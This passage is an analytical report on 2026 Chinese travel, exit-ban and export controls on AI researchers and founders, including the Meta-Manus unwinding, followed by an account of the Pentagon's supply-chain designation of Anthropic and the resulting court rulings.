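The same month, insiders said that DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just made it China's best-known AI company, was making employees who worked on its models hand in their passports. It is not clear how many of its roughly 130 staff this affected, or whether the company or the state had ordered it. A company might hold passports simply to keep rivals from hiring its engineers. But officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening investors before they could meet its managers, so the state was at least taking a close interest.

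In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that certain people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad (reprinted in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Some AI engineers at private companies had already been required to tell the authorities about their travel plans. Officials chose people for the new requirement by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer, and had notified founders, researchers and executives of it. Bloomberg could not establish how many people or which jobs the requirement covered.

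The change from reporting a trip to needing approval means that researchers cannot leave until an official acts, even if no official objects. A slow answer can therefore make them miss a conference, just as a refusal would.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the travel approval requirement to some families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that several people had already received notice. Officials planned to add more names over time, but the sources didn't know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list.

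Officials can control a researcher's travel by controlling her family's. A scientist who goes to a conference while her husband and children stay in Beijing has a strong reason to come back. A family holiday can also be the first stage of a move abroad, and officials could prevent the move by asking about the trip in advance. China already treats the families of nuclear scientists and state executives in much the same way.

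Both reports of travel approvals come from Bloomberg. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's questions for either report, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek replied in May. Other outlets, such as the Australian technology magazine Information Age, have repeated the account without confirming it. The account is still believable because it cites several people and describes an extension of a long-standing Chinese practice in the state sector, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the list.

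### Order No. 841

Premier Li Qiang signed the order, which the law firm CMS dates to 22 July 2026 in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). State media published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles concern safety warnings for tourists, visa applications and the agents who help people with paperwork. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures" and does not refer to technology.

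Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints Article 4 in Chinese and English. The article allows exit bans on three grounds.

| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
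| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade and the like, where this may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No stated term |

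Administrative detention is a short punishment that police can impose without a trial. Someone who faces a ban for a border offence has therefore already served a penalty when the immigration authorities consider how serious the offence was and whether a ban would prevent further offences. A provincial government can act on activity abroad only after a Chinese embassy or another body has verified the facts.

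The technology ground requires neither of these steps. It applies to Chinese citizens who have broken a rule in a way that "may" endanger industrial or technological security. The breach need not have caused actual harm, and the person need not have already been fined, detained or convicted. The ministry that issues export licences can apparently decide both that an engineer broke the licensing rules and that the engineer must stay in China.

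Article 4 also sets no minimum or maximum length for a technology ban and no required review date. DLA Piper notes that this ground has no fixed time limit, and Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that there is no "uniform fixed term". Their wording leaves open the possibility that the ministry will set an end date in each decision, but the order does not require it to. The drafters included a three-year limit in the two preceding sentences of the article, so they probably left it out here on purpose.

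Article 6 requires the authority that decides on a ban to promptly tell the immigration authorities. It must also give the person a written statement of the facts, reasons and legal basis, and explain how to challenge the decision. Under China's general administrative law, someone who disputes a ministry's decision can ask the same ministry to reconsider it or can sue in court. The order creates no new form of appeal.

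The authority can withhold the notice if it might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This exception could easily cover most technology bans, because official Chinese doctrine treats technological security as part of national security. Song and Guan describe the written notice as coming before the ban, but Article 6 sets no deadline for it. Border officers tell a traveller only what the deciding authority has passed on. An engineer could therefore learn about a ban at the airport and leave without being given a reason to contest.

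### Strategic value without a violation

Song and Guan argue that the technology ground requires a violation, so officials may not use it against someone solely because of that person's occupation or employer. This is a natural reading of Article 4. Yet the approvals Bloomberg describes depend on a person's importance to the country, and a researcher can be on the list without having broken any rule. The order also cannot be the basis for the earlier approvals, because officials were already requiring them in May. It has no provision for the spouses and children of AI executives, and Bloomberg describes the order and the family approvals as separate measures.

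An older and broader power in Chinese law, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, allows a ministry to stop people from leaving China on grounds of national security and interests, even if they have committed no violation. A ministry could reason that a leading model designer might be hired in California and that this would harm China's interests. The limit that Song and Guan find in Article 4 gives such a person little protection, because the ministry can use the older law instead.

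The approvals may not rest on formal decisions. Song and Guan explain that when public officials travel without their employer's permission, it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. The border authorities enforce a ban only when a competent authority has formally imposed one and notified them. If the same is true of private AI researchers, some of those on Bloomberg's list may be able to board a plane without approval. Few would try, because a founder whose company needs licences, state customers and permission to list its shares has good reason to do what officials ask, even if they cannot legally stop him.

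The order may matter more for people who are changing jobs or moving a company. Song and Guan tell companies to look closely when a core team relocates, employees join a foreign competitor, or a change of control takes technology abroad. They also advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, as it can under the American deemed export rule, and to record in writing what key staff may discuss before those staff travel. The hardest case is a researcher who carries no files but remembers how her team trained its model. Article 4 leaves the ministry to decide whether she exports technology by using that memory at a new job abroad.

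### The draft export list of October 2026

The technology ground applies only when someone has broken a rule, so each rule China adds can widen it. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Xinhua lists software that generates and mutates malicious code among the technologies that would be banned, and AI tools that help find security flaws among those that would need a licence.

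KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for settings such as defence systems. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), ties the 2 trillion threshold to training on "important data", so the scope will depend on the final wording. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have at least 2 trillion parameters.

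Under the draft, companies could still let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or website, but installing it on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and a company that wanted to publish its model openly would get a licence almost automatically.

Chinese companies regularly publish their model weights, and the draft would let them continue, but the people who produced the weights reportedly need permission to travel, even on holiday. The most likely explanation for this difference is that the state expects to gain when foreigners build on Chinese models but doesn't want to lose the people who can make the next one. Outsiders can learn little from the weights about how the team prepared its data or why a training run went wrong.

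One part of the October announcement applied at once, requiring exporters of any of the 40 technologies to register from 16 October, even for transactions already under way. The requirement covers foreign licences, transfers of intellectual property and deals that put the Chinese owner of a technology under foreign control. Since Article 4 refers to export-control, technology-trade and similar rules, failing to register could perhaps already expose a founder to an exit ban. Nobody outside the ministries can tell whether they would use Article 4 that way.

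New rules on overseas investment, which restrict a founder's money and company structure rather than his passport, followed on 1 December. Chinese investors who put money into a non-sensitive project through a foreign company they control must now report it at least ten working days in advance, whatever the amount, whereas the earlier threshold was $300 million. Singh reports in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows* that the consultancy Eurasia Group considers the rules partly an attempt to stop technology and talent from leaving.

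### Beijing's reasons and its critics

The official aims of Order No. 841 are to standardise border administration, protect travellers' lawful rights and safeguard "sovereignty, security and development interests". At a press briefing, officials said the order mainly filled gaps in rules on the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of agents. The commerce ministry was more specific about the October draft. It said that criminals or hostile groups could use some AI tools to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. It also denied that the draft was aimed at any country.

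Misuse is a reasonable ground for controlling tools that write malicious code. It explains the travel approvals less well, because a researcher who takes a holiday in Japan poses little danger to infrastructure such as power grids. Commercial and strategic competition explains the approvals better, and the Chinese government has some reason to worry about it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He found it unsurprising that China wanted to stop its best people from leaving.

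Critics mostly object to the discretion the order gives officials. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He expected that outsiders would not learn how China would use its powers until there were actual cases. Chong also mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom the Chinese authorities detained in June. That case shows little about how China will use Article 4, because the article applies only to Chinese citizens.

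Human Rights in China (HRIC) criticised the ground covering activity abroad. HRIC (2026) points out that a ban on this ground requires no court, charge or defence, and that whether someone was banned for attending a rally or giving an interview overseas would depend on what the embassy reported. The person would also learn of the ban only after returning, when it was too late to stay away. The objection applies to the technology ground too, and is stronger there in one respect, because that ground lacks the three-year limit on bans for activity abroad.

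Defenders of the order can fairly say that it improves on what came before, because it names the authorities that decide and requires written reasons in ordinary cases. Neither provision helps much when a company has quietly taken an engineer's passport. Song and Guan expect the order to make border control more predictable. They may be right about border offences, where the grounds for a ban and its length are clear. For technology cases, the improvement depends on how often ministries withhold the notice, and they have no duty to publish that figure.

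### Whether the controls keep researchers in China

A travel ban keeps a person in China for as long as officials enforce it. It is much less clear that such bans will give China more good AI researchers in ten years. People not yet covered can see what happens to those who are, and Bloomberg suggested that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers.

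An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 200 senior researchers are on the list, and the controls cut the share who emigrate each year from 5% to 1%. China keeps eight people a year who would have left. Suppose another 10,000 younger researchers are not on the list, and 2% of them, or 200, leave each year. If worry about future controls raises this to 2.1%, ten more leave each year, which is two more than the controls kept. The eight are worth far more at first, but a state that wants to lead in AI for decades also needs the ten, and it won't know for years which of them would have been outstanding.

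The controls may also discourage people from coming back. Walsh credits China with doing a "very good job" of bringing AI researchers home in recent years, but thinks these returns "might be one way journeys" from now on. A Chinese scientist in Toronto could put off returning for that reason, and counts of departures would not include her because she had already left.

The best evidence that people are leaving because of the controls comes from interviews in Singapore. Several recent arrivals gave the reported restrictions on relatives as a reason for not going back, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, and one called China "suffocating". The article also describes founders who now start their companies in Singapore and are more discreet about moving. Their remarks show that a reported restriction can drive people away even if officials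 apply it to very few, but they don't confirm that the family approvals exist, because these people were reacting to news reports.

Interviews in Singapore can't show how large the controls' effect is, because they miss anyone the controls kept in China. The people who left also had plenty of other reasons to go. One Singapore-registered company estimated that it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese AI developers, had fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs of the year, and a price war was hurting AI companies across China. Singapore was also already a popular destination. Carnegie China, a think tank, followed 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and found that Singapore ranked fifth among the places where leading Chinese researchers went for postgraduate study.

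Travel controls may also fail to stop founders from moving profits and ownership abroad. Contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China, do most of the engineering for the company that hoped for an American valuation. Its profits and ownership can end up abroad without the engineers travelling. The October registration rule and the December investment rules fit this problem better than exit bans do.

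Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between countries because they have the money and connections. Li thinks students and mid-career engineers will move less, and that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning unwritten knowledge. The remarks, in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), concern American visa rules and security reviews as well as Chinese controls. But China's travel approvals, as Bloomberg describes them, affect the elite first. If Li is right about everyone else, both groups will travel less, and Chinese laboratories and their foreign colleagues will learn less from each other.

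American officials once confined Qian Xuesen in the hope that this kind of isolation would make his knowledge of rockets out of date. An AI researcher in Hangzhou can keep up far more easily, because most papers appear online and China has many strong laboratories. Chinese start-ups narrowed the gap with their American rivals in the summer of 2026, after the approvals had begun. That is some evidence that the controls did no immediate damage, but a few months is too short to show much. Researchers used the addresses on published papers to count departures after the China Initiative, and the same method should give a better answer here once a year or two of papers has accumulated.

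## Manus and the founders barred from leaving China

Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao are the best-known AI founders whom China has reportedly stopped from leaving the country. Their company, Manus, moved from Beijing to Singapore and then sold itself to the American company Meta. China ordered the parties to undo the sale, and Meta gave up Manus within eight months of announcing the purchase. The order is public, but almost all outside knowledge of the travel restrictions comes from unnamed sources.

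### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao's company Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's article for the legal publisher Chambers. A sister company in Singapore followed around 2023. Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It has no large model of its own and uses other companies' models. The company released it by invitation in March 2025, and it grew quickly.

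That spring the company raised $75 million in a round led by the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark. The US restricts investment in Chinese AI, and its Treasury looked into the deal, according to a Semafor report cited in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). Gordon adds that a Singaporean company could hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that the US keeps from China. US restrictions, as well as conditions in China, therefore gave Manus reasons to leave Beijing.

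Manus announced its move to Singapore in July 2025. It sharply cut its team in China, keeping only core technical staff, and stopped offering its services there, according to media reports repeated by the state newspaper Global Times. By December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December. Neither company disclosed the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), Meta said that Manus would have no Chinese ownership after the deal and would close its remaining operations in China. The sale was complete before the end of the month, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), so any Chinese objection would mean undoing a finished deal.

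### The summons to Beijing

On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that companies investing abroad, exporting technology or selling themselves to foreign buyers must comply with Chinese law, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). The spokesman said the ministry would work with other departments to assess the purchase.

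In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that houses the office for foreign investment security reviews, summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. Xiao was the chief executive and Ji the chief scientist, and both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Neither man had been charged, and Manus was seeking legal help, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

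The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Chambers, gave a milder account in which officials advised the two not to leave for the time being but imposed no formal exit ban. The foreign ministry said on 26 March that it was not aware of any ban, and the commerce ministry gave the same answer on 2 April.

The two newspapers may be describing the same conversation, because official advice can keep a founder in China as effectively as a formal ban. Nobody has established which law, if any, the officials relied on, but it can't have been Order No. 841, which took effect only in September.

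### The order of 27 April

On 27 April the commission announced in one sentence that the security review office had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) prints the announcement, which gives no reasons.

China's security review covers purchases that give a foreign buyer control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important internet services or "key technologies". Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that control can mean owning more than half the shares or having real influence over a company's decisions, staff or technology. The parties must file before they carry out the deal. Officials then have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one, which they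 can extend. If officials prohibit a completed investment, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position. The decision is final under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, so Meta could not ask for reconsideration or sue in a Chinese court.

The review rules apply to foreign investment within China, but Meta bought a Singaporean company. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* called jurisdiction an open question for this reason. China's best answer is that the Foreign Investment Law covers investment made "directly or indirectly". The commission also prohibited the purchase of a "project" and did not name the company in Singapore. Chambers reads this as treating the research in Beijing, the move abroad and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*,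 a Chinese law firm's analysis, likewise links the transfer of Chinese assets abroad to the later sale.

Morgan Lewis (2026) states more firmly that the case established a principle under which the commission looks at where a technology came from, regardless of where the company is now based. That is a reasonable inference by lawyers, but the commission has published no reasoning to confirm it.

The sources also disagree about whether the original Chinese company still existed. Morgan Lewis writes that it did not, whereas Bloomberg reported in March that Beijing Butterfly Effect was still on the register. If Bloomberg is right, there was still a Chinese company the review could apply to, but if Morgan Lewis is right, China is making the much broader claim that it has authority over a technology even after its makers have closed their company there.

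Technology export rules offered another possible ground. Zhou thinks Manus's algorithms and system design may have needed approval before they left China. But Chambers points out that the relevant entry in the export catalogue at the time covered speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if they were specifically designed for Chinese or minority languages. Nothing public shows that Manus's technology was covered by that entry. The Jerusalem Post reported that Chinese authorities had said the deal violated outbound investment laws. The commerce ministry's January statement only listed those laws among the rules it would check.

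The United States had already moved to undo a completed technology deal. In August 2020 it ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up TikTok's American business, nearly three years after the purchase that business was built on. TikTok had an obvious American connection, with about 170 million users in the country by the time its case reached the Supreme Court. When Congress later passed a law forcing a sale, it published its reasons, and the company was able to challenge the law in court, though it lost. In the Manus case, Meta received a one-sentence decision that it could not appeal.

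### What Beijing, Meta and Singapore said

Meta said before and after the order that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. The public record contains no threat by Meta to defy China.

The foreign ministry said on 28 April that China reviews foreign investment according to law. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the decision did not ban AI companies from going abroad, though it called the intervention unusual in its timing and force. Analysts quoted by Global Times said the approach did not target any particular country or company. Stefanie Kam of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore disagrees. She told Lianhe Zaobao in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* that Beijing objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's business. Her reading fits later events better, since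 Manus soon raised new money and expanded with no sign of official opposition.

Singapore did not comment for more than two months. On 6 July the minister Chee Hong Tat told a forum that China's intervention had not violated local laws and that Singapore respected the security considerations of both China and the United States, according to Caixin Global (2026). He said the government had seen no need to comment earlier. Singapore had the best grounds to complain that another state was giving orders about a company on its soil, but it chose not to, so founders who move there can't count on its government to side with them against Beijing.

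### How two people gave Beijing a hold over the deal

Chinese officials had no power to enforce their order in Singapore or California. Jeremie Jourdan, a competition lawyer in Brussels, told Reuters that the company's move would make enforcement harder, but that China might pressure Meta through Meta's assets in China.

Xiao and Ji gave Beijing more direct leverage over Meta. Meta had largely bought a team that knew how to improve the product, and the team's two leaders could no longer join their colleagues. If Meta had fought the order, the founders might have been stuck in China indefinitely, because the restriction had no announced end date. They therefore had a strong personal interest in a settlement, and Meta would have had to defend its purchase at the expense of two people who had just joined it. The commission had this leverage a month before it issued the order.

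The travel ban probably added to other pressures to reverse the sale. Manus's old shareholders included Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and the investment firms HongShan and ZhenFund, all of which need good relations with Chinese regulators. Meta earns a great deal from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. No published document makes the founders' freedom to travel a condition of the sale's reversal, and Meta might have complied without the ban. But the idea of detaining a founder as a bargaining chip was familiar to Chinese officials, who had warned AI founders in 2025 that the United States might do so.

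This kind of pressure works only on people who are in China. If Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore, the commission could have issued the same order but could not have kept them from their work. The next founders to be summoned will know what happened in March, and some may decline to go. Foreigners in China may face similar pressure. The Jerusalem Post reports that two decrees of April 2026 allow China to bar employees of foreign companies from leaving if those companies help enforce foreign sanctions against it.

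### Buying the company back

Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent and HongShan had received their share of the money. In June, early Chinese investors were planning to buy the company back at the price Meta had paid, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国投资者计划以20亿美元回购Manus* (2026). In July, Reuters reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to udn's *Manus將恢復獨立營運 創辦人旅行禁令傳擬解禁*. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) lists Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, but not Benchmark, among the buyers and gives the price as $2 billion, citing unnamed market sources.

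On 11 August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta. Some of them would have to back up their data and restore it later, which the company said was necessary to comply with regulations in certain jurisdictions. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao.

Meta owned Manus for about eight months, and any of its engineers who studied the system still know how it works, even if the shares and user accounts are returned. Chambers doubts that the parties could fully delete shared data or reverse the merging of teams, and no regulator has published a check of what Meta kept.

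On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and the investment firm IDG led the round, which valued the company at $4 billion. That figure includes the new cash, so the existing business was worth at most $3.5 billion on paper, up to 75% more than the reported buyback price of $2 billion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned against comparing a paper valuation with Meta's cash offer. Still, the investors who had to raise the buyback money in the summer seem to have done well.

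### Whether the travel bans ended

In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel bans after the sale was cancelled, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Regulators had assured Manus that they would leave its business alone once it separated from Meta, and Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore.

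Lianhe Zaobao reported in October that the restrictions on both men were over. It said Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus released version 2.0 of its agent. The newspaper's December article, *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), repeated that the restrictions had ended, but it cited an earlier report of the newspaper's own, so it adds little.

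Xiao's ban has very probably ended, since he could hardly have travelled abroad under it. The evidence that Ji's has ended is weaker, because it rests on an unnamed source and no trip has been reported. An official announcement is unlikely for either man, since the ministries that answered questions about the bans never acknowledged that they existed.

### Order No. 837

The State Council approved new outbound investment regulations, Order No. 837, on 17 April, and they took effect on 1 July. The approval came ten days before the Manus decision, when officials had already been examining the deal for months. The earlier rules mainly covered companies, but the new ones also count individuals living in China as investors, according to Reed Smith (2026). They cover indirect investments and the acquisition of control or management rights, and they create a separate security review for outbound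 investments.

If the government finds a danger in that review, it can order investors to sell their shares or stop investing, and fine those who disobey. The Jerusalem Post calls the regulations the first comprehensive legal basis for undoing completed deals abroad.

If China bans a technology from export, Article 13 forbids investors to transfer it by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, or giving cross-border guidance or training. The Jerusalem Post calls this a ban on unapproved transfers of talent in sensitive sectors, but the passage it quotes is narrower. An engineer may still move to Singapore, as long as the move doesn't transfer prohibited technology.

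If these rules had been in force in 2025, officials could have examined Manus's move to Singapore instead of waiting for an American buyer and then arguing that a purchase in Singapore was investment in China. Article 13 might not have stopped the move, because Manus's technology may not have been on the prohibited list, but the new security review doesn't depend on that list. The rules would have less effect on a founder who had lived abroad for years and started the company there.

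### American money and where founders go

Chinese regulators were also moving to control investment before it reached a company. Gordon writes that, shortly before the April order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American money, and that ByteDance and Moonshot AI had received warnings. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* lists the developer StepFun among the companies warned, and describes the warnings as informal advice that also covered other foreign investors. Reports of private advice are weak evidence of a general policy, but companies may well follow the advice even without a rule.

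US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 also limit American funding of some Chinese AI systems, which is why Benchmark's stake in Manus had attracted attention. A Chinese founder who wants American money may now need to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments.

Critics call moving to Singapore to get round this "Singapore-washing", and the practice had a poor record even before Manus tried it. TikTok set up an international headquarters in Singapore but still faced a ban in the United States, and the fashion company Shein became Singaporean but failed to list its shares in New York. China's securities regulator was also tightening its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which a company incorporated offshore owns a business in China and usually lists in Hong Kong.

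Gordon expects some founders to start abroad, so that they have no Chinese company to leave behind. This would be the natural response to the Manus case, because China based its claim on work done in Beijing. Some of the founders interviewed in Singapore later in 2026 had done this, but nobody has published a count. Founders who start abroad also give up easy access to Chinese engineers and customers, which was much of the reason for starting in Beijing.

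Lee expects more companies to expand abroad with Chinese capital and eventually list on Chinese markets. Manus is now doing the first of these. Its owners are mostly Chinese, and it still runs its foreign business from Singapore, where it has more than a hundred employees. It is also developing a product for the Chinese market, which it had left the year before, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing.

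## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic, an American AI company, off from the whole defence industry after the two sides failed to agree on a contract. Anthropic would not let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic won its challenge to one designation in August and lost its challenge to the other in September. The contract emails, the official memo and the judges' reasons are in court records, whereas most of the Chinese cases rest on unnamed sources.

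### How a contract dispute became a ban

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on 27 August. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

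The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude whose usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

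Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

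At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would stop a cloud provider with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

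The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower and barred Anthropic only from supplying the department, directly or as a subcontractor. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10, the statute aimed at sabotage by an adversary, and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in a district court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

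| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: government wins, two to one |

Anthropic had to win both cases to get back into defence work, while the government needed to win only one to keep it out.

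### Why the D.C. Circuit refused a stay

On 8 April 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges declined in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. They called the legal questions novel and difficult and did not try to answer them. They compared the harm each side would suffer and found that the government's would be greater.

Anthropic stood to lose money it could never recover, but the amount was unclear. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. Both remarks were meant to reassure people, but the judges used them as evidence that the damage might be limited.

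On the other side, they thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an armed conflict. They noted that the department relied on Anthropic for updates and that the two had recently disagreed about which operations the existing policy allowed.

The judges may have overestimated how much a stay would interfere with the military. Lin's injunction of 26 March had suspended the other designation but left the department free to switch AI suppliers by ordinary means. A similar order in Washington would mainly have protected Anthropic's work as a subcontractor.

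Todd Blanche, by then acting attorney general, called the refusal "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That was an overstatement, because the judges also called Anthropic's challenges substantial and put the case on a fast schedule.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because she found no important fact in dispute. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same without the speech.

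Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In a four-page memo, the only written analysis behind the designation, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The department had accepted the same two limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and it first raised one after the dispute became public.

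The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, partly because the private talks had stayed cordial and continued after the ban. She also declined to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer, because customers cannot order other companies to boycott a supplier.

She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them beforehand. An answer could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, where Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. No one disputed that once the department installs a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it or switch it off. The department also tests each new version and decides when to use it. Michael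 repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

Lin also found several faults under administrative law. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which did not fit a company that had openly stated its terms. Hegseth had not told Congress what milder measures he had considered, though the law required him to. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. Michael had dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, which suggested that he was trying to justify a decision already made.

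Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing the wider bans, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### The case for the Pentagon

The government's case is much stronger without the suggestion that Anthropic might commit sabotage. A military has to know that its tools will work in a crisis, and it can't plan operations around a supplier's limits. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act would have to wait for a company's permission to do something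 Congress had not forbidden.

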